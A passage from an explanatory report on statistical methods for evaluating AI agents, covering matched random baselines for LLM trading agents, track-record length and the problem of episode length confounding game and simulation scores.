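Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent and δ is the improvement to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at 80%. With the typical σ of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

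More runs do not remove luck that all the runs share. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested an agent that handles customer requests with simulated office software whose tools fail at random. The agent ran each of 16 tasks under eight schedules of failures, eight times per schedule. Before training, the schedule accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in the agent's reward. More runs under a single schedule would not average out that part. Similarly, a hundred seeds of one of Wang's agents would all have traded the same year of prices.

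If ten runs of an agent cover the same dates, the evaluator should therefore build the copies by shifting all ten schedules by the same number of days, then compare the average of the ten runs with the average of their copies. The reason is the same as for keeping all of a day's trades together in a copy.

### How long must the record be?

The information ratio (IR) is an agent's average yearly return above a benchmark divided by how much that excess return varies from year to year. For this test the benchmark is the average matched copy. Firstlinks, an investment website, gives the key relation:

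t = IR × √(years)

The t-statistic is the number of standard errors by which the result differs from zero, and 1.96 is the usual threshold. The site gives the example of a fund manager with an information ratio of 1 after one year. An unskilled manager has about a 17% chance of such a record.

An agent with an annualized information ratio of IR needs (1.96 / IR)² years to reach t = 1.96 on average, so it still misses that threshold about half the time. For 80% power, it needs ((1.96 + 0.84) / IR)² years.

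| True information ratio | Years to reach significance on average | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With the DXAP fleet's 69 days of data, we could expect to detect only an information ratio of about 4.5 or more. The table also assumes that returns are fairly symmetric, with few extreme days. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the minimum track record length, a version of the calculation that adjusts for lopsided returns and extreme days. Rare large losses increase the time needed.

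Long histories do not always help, either. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) found twenty years of data too short to distinguish the Sharpe ratios of six portfolios. An agent's edge may also fade while the evaluator waits. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) calculates how slowly a steadily decaying edge must fade to be confirmed with a 5% one-sided threshold and 90% power. An edge with a starting Sharpe ratio of 1 must take at least 11.9 years to halve, and one with a starting ratio of 2 at least 3 years. If the edge fades faster, no test meets that standard, however long it runs.

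### Scoring single decisions

An agent may make hundreds of choices in a year, and a single yearly return makes poor use of them. *Quant 4.0* (2023) states a rule from investment theory that connects the two:

IR = IC × √breadth

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between an agent's forecasts and what happens, and breadth is the number of independent decisions it makes a year. An agent with an IC of 0.05 and a breadth of 100 has an information ratio of 0.5 and needs about 15 years to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. With a breadth of 1,537, it needs one year. Either way, it needs (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 1,537, independent decisions.

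A portfolio's return does not always reflect this breadth. If an agent puts most of its money into three shares, luck in those three outweighs the evidence from its other choices. Scoring each choice against random alternatives from the same day gives every choice equal weight and removes the market's move that day. But more decisions do not always give better evidence. *Quant 4.0* points out that a trader who accepts weaker signals to trade more often may lower the IC.

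The rule counts only independent decisions. An agent that buys something every day and holds it for ten days makes 250 decisions a year, but consecutive decisions share nine of their ten days of returns. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026), a study of risk measures, estimates that 250 overlapping ten-day periods are equivalent to about 25 independent ones, or about 57 when judged by the precision of one estimate of extreme losses. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), about 7,400 overlapping share holdings amount to about 84 independent positions. For an agent with an IC of 0.05, the expected t would be 4.3 with 7,400 independent decisions, far beyond the threshold, but with 84 it is 0.46, which is indistinguishable from luck.

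### Reading a failure to beat the baseline

When an agent does not clearly beat its baseline, it may have no skill, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. The uncertainty range around the margin helps tell these apart. If the agent beat its baseline by 1 point with a range of −6 to +8, an edge of 5 points remains possible. If the range is −0.3 to +0.4, any edge is too small to matter for most purposes.

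Sakib applied this reasoning to a training method that gives all attempts at a task the same random failures. When the failures were grading errors, the method improved the learning score by 0.003, with a range of −0.029 to +0.033. Because that range just includes the 0.03 gain he had set as the target beforehand, he called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect.

An evaluator can also measure a test's power by adding an effect of known size to the data and checking how often the test detects it. Jonnalagedda and colleagues did this with their company data. Their test detected an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation in only 47% of trials when an action occurred 200 times, and it needed about 752 occurrences to reach 80%. Forty of their 71 types of action occurred less often than that, so failing to find an effect for one of them is weak evidence that the effect is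 absent.

To find out how large an edge the test can detect, the evaluator of a trading agent can improve a few of the random copies' trades, for example by replacing one random share in twenty with one that went on to rise. The evaluator then repeats this with larger and smaller edges. If the test detects a 2-point edge eight times in ten and the agent still fails, the agent probably lacks an edge that large. The failure is almost no evidence of that if the test detects such an edge only one time in ten.

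It is best to do this calculation before running the agent. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) did so in studying rules for selecting trading strategies. With 322 days of training data and a minimum holding time of 30 days, each strategy could make at most 13 trades. Detecting an average gain of 1.25% per trade would have taken 93 trades, and comparing whole portfolios would have taken roughly 37 years. The paper called that comparison undecidable and planted known effects instead. It then tested the selection rule against coin flips that accepted strategies at the same rate, so that a rule could not win merely by accepting fewer.

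## Do AI trading agents beat matched baselines?

On the evidence so far, AI trading agents choose what to buy about as well as matched baselines that choose at random. Researchers have tested their timing far less, and the existing evidence looks poor. A few results favour the agents, but they come from short periods or from comparisons that only partly control for exposure.

### Random stocks in place of the agents' choices

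The largest test is Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, from November 2026. It replays a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth market close, the model receives one prompt with market readings, its portfolio, and prices and headlines for 56 large US stocks. It replies with orders, which fill at the next open, with trading costs included. The model can hold at most ten stocks and cannot borrow or sell short. Six models made 91 runs: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B.

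To make the random copies, Wang swapped the stock in each decision 1,000 times and every holding in the daily portfolio 200 times. Wang also estimated each run's alpha.

| Test over the 91 runs | Result | Expected without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, same-sector swaps: average percentile | 54 | 50 |
| Decisions: runs above the 95th percentile | 7 | about 4.6 |
| Decisions: runs below the 5th percentile | 6 | about 4.6 |
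| Whole portfolios, same-sector swaps: average percentile | 48 | 50 |
| Whole portfolios, swaps from any sector: average percentile | 55 | 50 |
| Runs with a significant alpha | 0 | about 4.6 |

If the 91 runs were independent, luck alone would typically move an average percentile by about 3 points in either direction, so averages of 54 and 48 are unremarkable, and 55 is at most a weak hint that the agents chose good sectors. Luck would also put seven or more runs above the 95th percentile about 17% of the time. Many of the runs share a model and all the runs in a period share a market, so the real margin for luck is wider.

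None of the alphas was significant, though chance alone should have produced four or five that were. Either the runs were too alike to count as 91 separate tests, or the standard errors were too wide. The pooled alpha, which is less noisy than any single run's, averaged −2.3% a year, with an uncertainty range of −4.7% to +0.1%. That leaves little room for a positive edge across these agents.

Wang split each run's return into alpha and the parts due to market and style exposure, then added up their absolute values. In the median run, the exposures made up 78% of that total.

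Twenty trading days after the agents bought a stock, it had beaten the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% on average, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The stocks they sold had beaten the fund by 0.94% over the same length of time. Both groups did well because the benchmark's stock list was favourable. The comparison with random copies matters because someone who only tested the purchases' excess return against zero would mistake the effect of that list for skill.

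The five models that traded more than a few times all preferred stocks with good news, although the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next week's return above the index. To test whether the headlines helped, Wang gave two of the models another company's headlines, which kept the amount and kind of news but removed its value as information. Their returns fell by 2.2 points on average, with a range from a 5.3-point drop to a 1.1-point rise. With no headlines, returns fell by 0.3 points. Reading the news may have helped modestly, but the quality of individual decisions shows no sign of it.

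Wang also notes that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in two of the three periods, returning 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. But trend following was the best of five textbook rules, which weakens this evidence. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, when four of the six models averaged more than 6%.

The smaller tests by Arora and Malpani and in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* also showed no sign of selection skill. The PPO agent's few clear wins came against a baseline with the wrong exposure.

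### Timing in the 2020 crash

Wang's swaps test selection only, because the copies keep the agent's timing.

The 2020 runs give a rough view of the agents' timing. On 19 February, at the market's peak, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks on average. On 23 March, after the market had fallen by about a third, they held 14%. Falling prices alone would have reduced a 69% share to about 60%, so the agents sold most of their stocks on the way down. At the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. An agent with timing skill would have held less in stocks at the peak and more at the bottom.

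Short selling went wrong in the same way. In a separate study, Wang let three models short any of nine stocks and funds. The stocks they shorted in 2020 beat the index fund by 2.2% over the next five days, because most of the shorts came after the crash. In 2022, when prices fell slowly, the stocks they shorted trailed the fund by 1.1%. Allowing shorts lowered the return by 14.4 points in 2020 and raised it by 9.0 points in 2022.

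A habit of cutting risk after losses could explain all of these results, since it helps in a long decline and hurts in a sharp crash with a quick recovery. The 2020 crash is also a single event, however many runs include it, so we can't conclude from it that the agents' timing is bad in general.

The alpha regression partly captures timing. It gives each run one beta for the whole period, so losses from badly timed changes in exposure mostly end up in alpha. In 2020, the runs without real names had average alphas of −8.4% a year for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama had positive alphas, and none was significant. A direct test of timing would move each run's share in stocks to other dates, as in the circular shifts above. Wang did not do this, and with one crash per period, there would be few independent shifts to compare.

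In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure timing from the agents' records by splitting profits and costs by source. They found that timing lost money for the model GLM-4.7 and that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its assets badly. They also concluded that capital, trading frequency and system design matter only by raising or lowering the value of the agent's timing. If so, timing deserves more matched tests.

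### Alpha Arena and a random trader

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, is the best-known public contest between trading models. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 and traded six cryptocurrencies with borrowed money for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives the final results.

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
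| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost about 28% of their money, although Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their accounts by 27 October.

Around that date, Magnus Ross built a random trader for a blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025). It traded the same assets with similar leverage and a similar trading frequency. A result as good as the best model's came up in about 10% of cases. Ross does not define a case, but he seems to mean a single random run. If so, and if the six models' luck were independent, the chance that at least one of six traders without skill would do as well is

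1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The models traded the same coins on the same days, so their luck was partly shared and the true chance is between 10% and 47%. Anywhere in that range, the best model's lead was not significant, even though Ross measured it at a time that strongly favored that model. Most of the lead had gone by the end of the season. Ross then plotted the final results against his random traders and judged by eye that no model had done better than chance.

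A single random trader can't closely match all six models because they traded so differently. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, about 13% of its starting money. Claude Sonnet made 38 trades, which would cost about $210 at Gemini's average fee, and it rarely sold short. A random trader matched to Gemini would therefore lose over ten percentage points more of its starting money to fees than one matched to Claude. Even without fees, Gemini would still have lost about $4,300.

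Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports on four later two-week contests in US technology stocks, in which eight models again started with $10,000 each. The models made a profit in 6 of the 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. In the contest where models knew how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 did best with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Grok may have chosen better trades, or it may have paid less in fees because it traded less. Telling these apart requires comparing each model with random traders that make the same number of trades.

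Business Standard also cites a tally of 11 such arenas by the blog Flat Circle. Every arena had at least one model that made money, but the median model was profitable in only two. Luck alone would often produce a winner. If each model had the 6-in-32 chance of a profit seen in Alpha Arena, and the results were independent, a field of eight would include at least one profitable model 81% of the time.

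### Removing exposure by regression

Other studies remove the effect of exposure with a regression instead of random copies. In KTD-Fin, Zhu and colleagues ran ten models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. The models saw only prices and figures calculated from them, with the shares' names and the dates disguised. Five of the ten beat the 36.9% return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

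For each day, Zhu and colleagues explained the return of every stock by a part common to all stocks, nine style measures such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder specific to that stock:

stock's return = common part + sum of (style exposure × style return) + remainder

An agent's selection return is the sum of these remainders, each weighted by how much of that stock the agent held. The table gives the three parts in percentage points over the whole test, and each model's annual turnover as a multiple of its portfolio.

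| Model | Common | Style | Selection | Total | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | +53.3 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | +48.6 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | +33.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 | 14 |
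| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | +23.4 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | +5.1 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

Every model gained between 47 and 71 points from market and style exposure. Selection lowered the results of nine models and made almost no difference for the tenth, so even the models that beat the index did so through that exposure. The models leaned toward volatile stocks that had recently moved a lot.

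The four models that traded most have the four worst selection figures. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to poor picks, but trading costs probably contributed. The three parts add up to the whole return, so the selection figures most likely include those costs. The simulation charged 5 basis points for a purchase and 15 for a sale. If turnover counts purchases and sales together, GLM-5.1 paid about 10% of its portfolio a year in costs, which would account for roughly 22 of the 61.9 points it lost. Random copies with the same turnover would pay the same costs, so any remaining gap between them and the model would come from the choice of stocks.

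Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, randomised the stocks in a different way. They tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, using stocks drawn at random from past members of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the market. The agents then chose when to buy and sell each stock, so this is mainly a test of timing.

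On these random stocks, buy-and-hold earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. Earlier studies had tested such agents for a few months on a handful of famous stocks. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla over six months. When Li and colleagues reran the agent over the same period, it gained 20% with one model and 5% with another.

Buy-and-hold is not a matched baseline, because the agents spent part of the time out of a market that mostly rose. An agent that enters and leaves at random and is in the market half the time earns half of buy-and-hold's average return above cash, with volatility lower by a factor of about √2, so its Sharpe ratio is about 0.71 times that of buy-and-hold. The last column of the table applies this factor as a rough stand-in for a matched baseline, ignoring costs and the interest on idle cash.

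| Years | Buy-and-hold | FinAgent | FinMem | Random, half the time in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 up 20% or more | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 | about 0.43 |
| S&P 500 down 20% or more | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 | about −0.20 |

FinMem and FinAgent both fall short of the rough estimate in good and bad years. Trading costs may explain part of FinMem's result, since it spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent.

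Neither agent had statistically significant alpha in a regression on the market. The most favourable case was FinAgent trading stocks that had recently risen, where it earned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buy-and-hold. Its alpha there was 6.6% a year, but the p-value was 0.35, so luck could easily account for it.

### Random portfolios against portfolios built by models

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison with random choices. Its system manages $1 million in S&P 500 stocks. Six analyst programs, all running on the same language model, score up to 50 easily traded stocks on prices, news, company filings and similar information. A second model turns the scores into a portfolio of at most 20 stocks, with no more than 10% in any one. In the main test, the system bought the portfolio on 2 March 2026 and held it for 44 trading days, until 1 May.

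The random baseline put equal amounts into about 20 randomly drawn stocks and traded about as much as the constructors did. Another baseline put equal amounts into the 20 or so stocks that the analysts scored highest. The table gives returns after costs, averaged over three runs of the analysts.

| Who built the portfolio | GPT-5 analysts | DeepSeek-V3.2 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 7.0% |
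| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal amounts in the top-scored stocks | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Equal amounts in random stocks | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| S&P 500 fund | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Nine of the ten model-built portfolios beat the random average, some by more than ten points. GPT-5 working with its own analysts beat random stocks by 11.8 points, of which 6.5 came from the analysts' ranking and 5.3 from the constructor's choice of weights. With the DeepSeek analysts, no constructor beat a portfolio with equal amounts in each stock.

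This is the strongest result in the agents' favour, but it does not show skill yet. Cai and colleagues drew only ten random portfolios, so even a model that beat all ten would have a p-value of 1/11, or about 9%. All the portfolios also share one purchase date, so a few stocks that happened to rise in those two months could produce the whole gap. Consistent with this, a baseline that used the same analyst scores but put more money into less volatile stocks earned under 1%, about the same as random picks. The gain therefore depended on holding the more volatile stocks, which is partly a style exposure. Cai and colleagues do not claim to have proven alpha.

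The constructors also traded daily over the same 44 days, using the DeepSeek analysts. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 13.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 9.7%, both ahead of the index. GPT-5, the best constructor in the main test, came last with 4.2%. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini traded more than 40 times the value of their portfolios, and they beat the index before costs but fell behind it after costs. The daily test had no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would beat random portfolios with the same turnover.

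### What the agents do well

Agents reliably follow rules about exposure, but no rule improved their choice of stocks. Wang added one line to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt asking for at least 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. The agent's share in stocks fell in all six paired runs, by 30.3 points on average, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. An instruction to keep half the money in cash at all times reduced the largest fall by 18.4 points. This instruction raised the return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, and the return over the three periods barely changed.

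This risk control helps an owner who wants smaller losses, but the credit for it belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. The three models in Wang's short-selling study also kept their own exposure low, never borrowing even though their accounts allowed positions worth up to twice their money.

Cai and colleagues also found that models followed their limits. In 90 portfolio proposals, no model broke the 10% limit on a single stock or the limit of 20 stocks. But following a limit is easier than reasoning well. *AStockArena* audited 3,198 decisions by 13 agents trading Chinese shares. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 10.84%, but the audit found gaps in its decision process at 68.3% of the trading points examined.

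News may have reduced the agents' risk a little. When Wang removed the headlines, the agents' worst five-day loss grew by 0.8 points (range 0.2 to 1.5). Replacing the headlines with another company's changed the loss by 0.6 points, with a range that included zero. Having some news to read therefore probably mattered more than its content.

Companies that sell trading agents also publish favourable records, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Naja and colleagues describe the agents of Hygentra.ai, which sells agent-based trading to private investors and brokers. Their record is unusually detailed and includes the profitable short seller Agent-2, but it has no matched baseline.

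### Models and information the tests left out

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. Li and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Wang's six models were small or mid-sized, and the strongest that Cai and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The strongest model in any of these trading comparisons was Claude Fable 5, whose choices were no better than chance in the seven-day replay in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. None of the comparisons included GPT-6 Astra, which did well at running a simulated company in CEO Arena. A stronger model might trade better, but the results so far give only mixed support for that. In KTD-Fin, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best selection figure, which was zero. In OpenPM, the stronger models built better portfolios than GPT-4o mini in the main test, but GPT-5 came last in the daily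 test.

The agents also had little information that other traders lacked. KTD-Fin gave them only prices. Wang's agents had public prices and headlines, one model call per decision, and no tools or long memory. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Protos that language models do not handle series of numbers well, "but that's all the context we gave them". None of these tests covers an agent with private data or a tested signal of its own.

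Trading faster might also give an agent an edge. Wang's agents decided at the close and traded at the next open, often hours after a headline. In 2026, ten large stocks moved 0.40% relative to the index in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. A faster agent might catch some of that move. But Wang's simulated trades at the first five-minute price after such a headline earned 0.28% by the next day's close, with a t-statistic of only 0.6. The test had 38 headlines from one earnings season, so it could have missed a real gain.

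All of the stock tests used large companies. News moves the prices of small companies more slowly, so an agent that reads news well would have more time to act on it. A matched test on small companies would need to draw its random replacements from companies of similar size and charge the higher costs of trading them. Otherwise, the agent could gain or lose against its copies just by trading different kinds of stock.

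## How can competence be separated from episode length?

Most trading tests give every agent the same number of days. In many games and simulations, however, an episode ends when the agent fails, so an agent that fails less often gets more time. Staying alive may be the skill under test, but extra time can also raise the score of an agent that makes no good use of it, because each step earns points or because the agent gets more chances to succeed by luck.

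### Pay per step and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has the same chance h of failing at every step. The chance that it is still playing after t steps is (1 − h)^t, and adding these chances up over all t gives an average episode of 1/h steps. If the game pays c points per step, then

expected score ≈ c / h

In a hypothetical game that pays one point per step, a random agent with a 2% chance of failing at each step lasts 50 steps on average. A trained agent lasts 150, and one that never moves lasts 200. The trained agent scores three times as much as random play but a quarter less than standing still. Moving is probably dangerous in this game, and the agent may have learned little more than to move less. Someone who saw only the comparison with random play would conclude that it had learned to play well.

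The survival bonus for simulated robots can hide incompetence in the same way. Suppose a robot gets 5 points per time step for surviving and 2 more for walking forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps. A robot that stands still for the whole episode scores 5,000, while one that walks for 400 time steps and then falls scores 2,800. Without the bonus, they score 0 and 800. The evaluator should therefore report the survival bonus and the walking reward separately, even if training needs the bonus.

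*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward for merely staying in the air from Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. An agent passes once the bird has cleared one pipe.

Repeated attempts raise scores even when the game gives no reward for survival. The formula is the same as for a lucky winner among many contestants, except that all the tries come from one long episode. A blind guesser with a 1% chance per try has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 95% chance in 300 tries.

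The two effects combine when an agent can fail or guess correctly at any step. If g is the chance of a lucky success per step and h is the chance of failure, the agent's probability of succeeding before it fails is about g / (g + h). With g at 1%, an agent that would last 50 steps on average before failing solves the task 33% of the time, and one that would last 150 solves it 60% of the time. The second agent solves the task almost twice as often only because it lasts longer, since both have the same chance of guessing correctly at each step.

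### Survival against simple policies

Even when survival is the goal, a long episode may come from one fixed setting. In *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*, Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2025) placed an agent among 40 simulated people, ten of them initially infected. At each step the agent chooses where to move and how strictly to follow protective measures such as mask-wearing, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The episode ends when the agent catches the disease or after 512 steps. The researchers trained agents with three methods and compared their episode lengths with those of three fixed policies.

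| Policy | Movement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | None |
| Random | Random | Random, half on average |
| Greedy | Away from the nearest infected person | Full |

Over 300 episodes each, all three kinds of trained agent lasted significantly longer than the stationary and random policies, whose durations did not differ significantly from each other. In a rank-based test, the greedy policy lasted longer than all three kinds of trained agent, although the average durations were similar. Ranks and averages can give different results because episode lengths are often skewed. In the example above, the random agent lasts 50 steps on average, but half of its episodes end by step 35.

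The comparison with the stationary and random policies does not separate moving well from wearing a mask. Full protection cuts the infection rate to a fifth. When the chance of infection at each step is small, the lifetime formula implies that an agent with full protection lasts up to about five times as long, even if it ignores everyone around it. The trained agents all learned to use maximum protection, so some of their lead comes from that constant setting. The real effect may be smaller than fivefold, since the random agent's partial protection did not make it last measurably longer than the stationary one. A stationary agent with full protection would have shown how much of the lead comes from protection alone.

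The greedy policy has the same protection as the trained agents, so comparing them tests movement, and the trained agents did no better. But when the simulated people commuted between home and work instead of wandering at random, an agent trained on this pattern lasted significantly longer than the greedy policy, which reacts only to the nearest infected person's current position. This is better evidence of skill than any margin over the stationary policy, because a mask alone can't explain it.

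The 300 episodes per method also came from only three training runs. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs treated the episodes as independent, but episodes from the same run all reflect what the agent happened to learn in that run. The wide margins over the blind policies are probably real, but the narrower differences between training methods are less certain.

Another approach is to divide an agent's average survival time in each game by a reference length, such as the median survival time of a random policy, as Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) did in *IPR-1*. This puts games that last seconds on the same scale as games that last minutes. But an agent can still score well by standing still. With the numbers above, the trained agent would score about 4.3 and the motionless one about 5.7. The random agent would score about 1.4 rather than 1, because its average of 50 steps is longer than its median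 of 35.

Zhang and colleagues also scored how well agents achieved each game's own goals, and the two measures gave different rankings. Their system, IPR, is a vision-language model that tries out moves in a learned simulator before acting. The table compares it with agents trained with PPO and with GPT-5, each given a particular objective. Scores are averaged over 200 games and scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

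| Agent | Objective | Survival | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | All three levels tested | 0.252 | 0.493 |
| PPO | Visit new situations | 0.114 | 0.609 |
| PPO | Survive | 0.125 | 0.588 |
| GPT-5 | Achieve goals | 0.108 | 0.371 |
| GPT-5 | Survive | 0.140 | 0.263 |

IPR scored about twice as high as the PPO agents on the survival scale but did worse on the goals. GPT-5 survived longer but achieved less when given the survival objective. An evaluator who used survival to measure competence would therefore have picked the wrong agent for many purposes. The controls were a random player and a human, so the table can't show how many of these agents would have outlived a player that pressed nothing.

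### Giving every agent the same time

The simplest remedy is a step limit. It reduces the advantage of agents that live long, but it also hides real differences between them. With a limit of T steps, the expected score in the one-point-per-step game is

c × (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

| Step limit | Random agent | Trained agent | Motionless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 43 | 44 |
| 500 | 50 | 145 | 184 |
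| None | 50 | 150 | 200 |

At 50 steps, the trained agent's lead over random play shrinks from 200% to 34%, and the trained agent nearly ties with the motionless one. Time limits therefore matter when comparing scores on Atari games, where a good player can survive for a very long time. Agents that all reach the limit may look equally good at surviving, and a higher limit can raise an agent's score even if it plays no better.

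A short limit also keeps agents from reaching the later parts of a game. In V-ICAL Bench, where agents watch short demonstration videos and then play, 12 of the 19 Atari games stop after 50 decisions. Fan and colleagues therefore began 174 of the 342 tasks partway through a game by replaying recorded human moves, which do not count toward the limit. Every agent then faces the same difficult position, whether or not it could have survived long enough to get there.

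An evaluator can give every agent the same total number of steps, restarting the game after each failure, instead of limiting each episode. Over 600 steps, all three agents in the example would collect 600 points. The random agent would fail about 12 times, the trained agent 4 times and the motionless one 3 times. This method completely removes the advantage that per-step rewards give to longer episodes. But if nobody counts the failures, a reckless agent loses nothing by dying, and each restart returns it to the opening, which may be the easiest place to score.

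*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tests exploration under an equal budget. Its system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program that predicts how each game works, and a statistical layer identifies the objects whose behaviour is still uncertain. The paper compares the full system with a version that lacks this layer and another that replaces it with random exploration. Whenever the version with random exploration proposes a new sequence of actions, it has a one-in-ten chance of heading for a random object instead. The table gives the results within 400 actions per game.

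| Version | Score out of 100 | Levels cleared | Games finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.0 | 141 of 183 | 13 of 25 |
| Without the statistical layer | 53.0 | 115 of 183 | 8 of 25 |
| Without the layer, with random exploration | 39.5 | 106 of 183 | 7 of 25 |

Because the budgets were equal, the full system did not do better simply by having more tries. This kind of random exploration did not make up for the missing layer, and apparently did harm. The result does not show how well a random player would do, because Claude still chose most of the actions in the weakest version. It also does not isolate the effect of choosing what to explore, because the control explored at a fixed rate that the researchers chose. A matched control would explore as often as the full system does, but pick its targets at random.

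The size of the advantage also depends on the budget. In the main test, each game ran for up to 2,000 actions, or until an agent had spent more than 500 on one level. The full system scored 78.4, against 58.2 without the layer, so the gap grew from 13 points to 20. A single cut-off would not have shown this change, and it could also have counted good play as failure. In the game re86, the full system finished in 850 actions, fewer than the human reference of 1,255, but a 400-action limit counts that as a failure.

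Scores at several checkpoints, for example after 100, 400 and 2,000 actions, show both early and late performance. If an agent fails before a checkpoint, the evaluator can carry its last score forward, which keeps every run in the comparison. Leaving out failed agents means comparing only the survivors, which can reverse the result.

Suppose half of a game's starting positions are easy and half are hard. From an easy start, agents A and B are both still playing at step 100, with 50 points each. From a hard start, A is still playing at step 100 with 20 points, while B has died with 10. Among runs still going at step 100, A averages 35 points and B averages 50. B looks better only because its worst runs are left out. With every run included, A averages 35 and B averages 30.

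### Dividing by length, or copying it

Score per step is easy to calculate from an existing log. If a trained agent collects 30 coins in 150 steps and a random one collects 10 in 50, both collect 0.2 per step, and the trained agent's whole lead comes from lasting longer. But the measure favors brief success. An agent that grabs 5 coins in 10 steps and then dies scores 0.5 per step, more than either of the others. In a game that rewards only survival, every agent has the same score per step, so the measure can't distinguish skilled agents from unskilled ones.

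Division also assumes that a step late in the episode offers the same opportunities as an early one. This is a problem in the epidemic simulation, where Rakhshandehroo and Coombs controlled for episode length by counting new infections per step among the other 40 people. The rate was 1.133 with the random policy and 0.890 with their best trained agent, a reduction of 21%. They say the rate fell because an agent that avoids infection doesn't pass the disease on.

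That explanation is hard to reconcile with the simulation's rules. An episode ends as soon as the agent catches the disease, so the agent cannot infect anyone under any policy. Episode length is a more likely cause. The rate of new infections changes as an outbreak develops, and longer episodes include more of its later stages. The agent also lasts longer when the outbreak happens to be mild. Dividing by the number of steps removes neither effect, but comparing policies over the same steps of the same simulated outbreaks would remove both.

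An evaluator can instead make the baseline's episodes last exactly as long as the agent's. Experimental psychologists call this a yoked control. In a typical experiment, one animal can end an electric shock by pressing a lever, while its partner receives shocks of the same length whatever it does. A later difference in behaviour can be attributed to control over the shocks, since both animals received the same amount of shock.

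For a game, the evaluator notes that the agent's episode lasted 150 steps and has a random player act for 150 steps from the same starting position. Suppose that random players collect 0.1 coins per step. An ordinary random player, which lasts 50 steps, collects 5 coins, and the yoked one collects 15. If the agent collected 24, its lead of 19 splits into two parts:

24 − 5 = (24 − 15) + (15 − 5)

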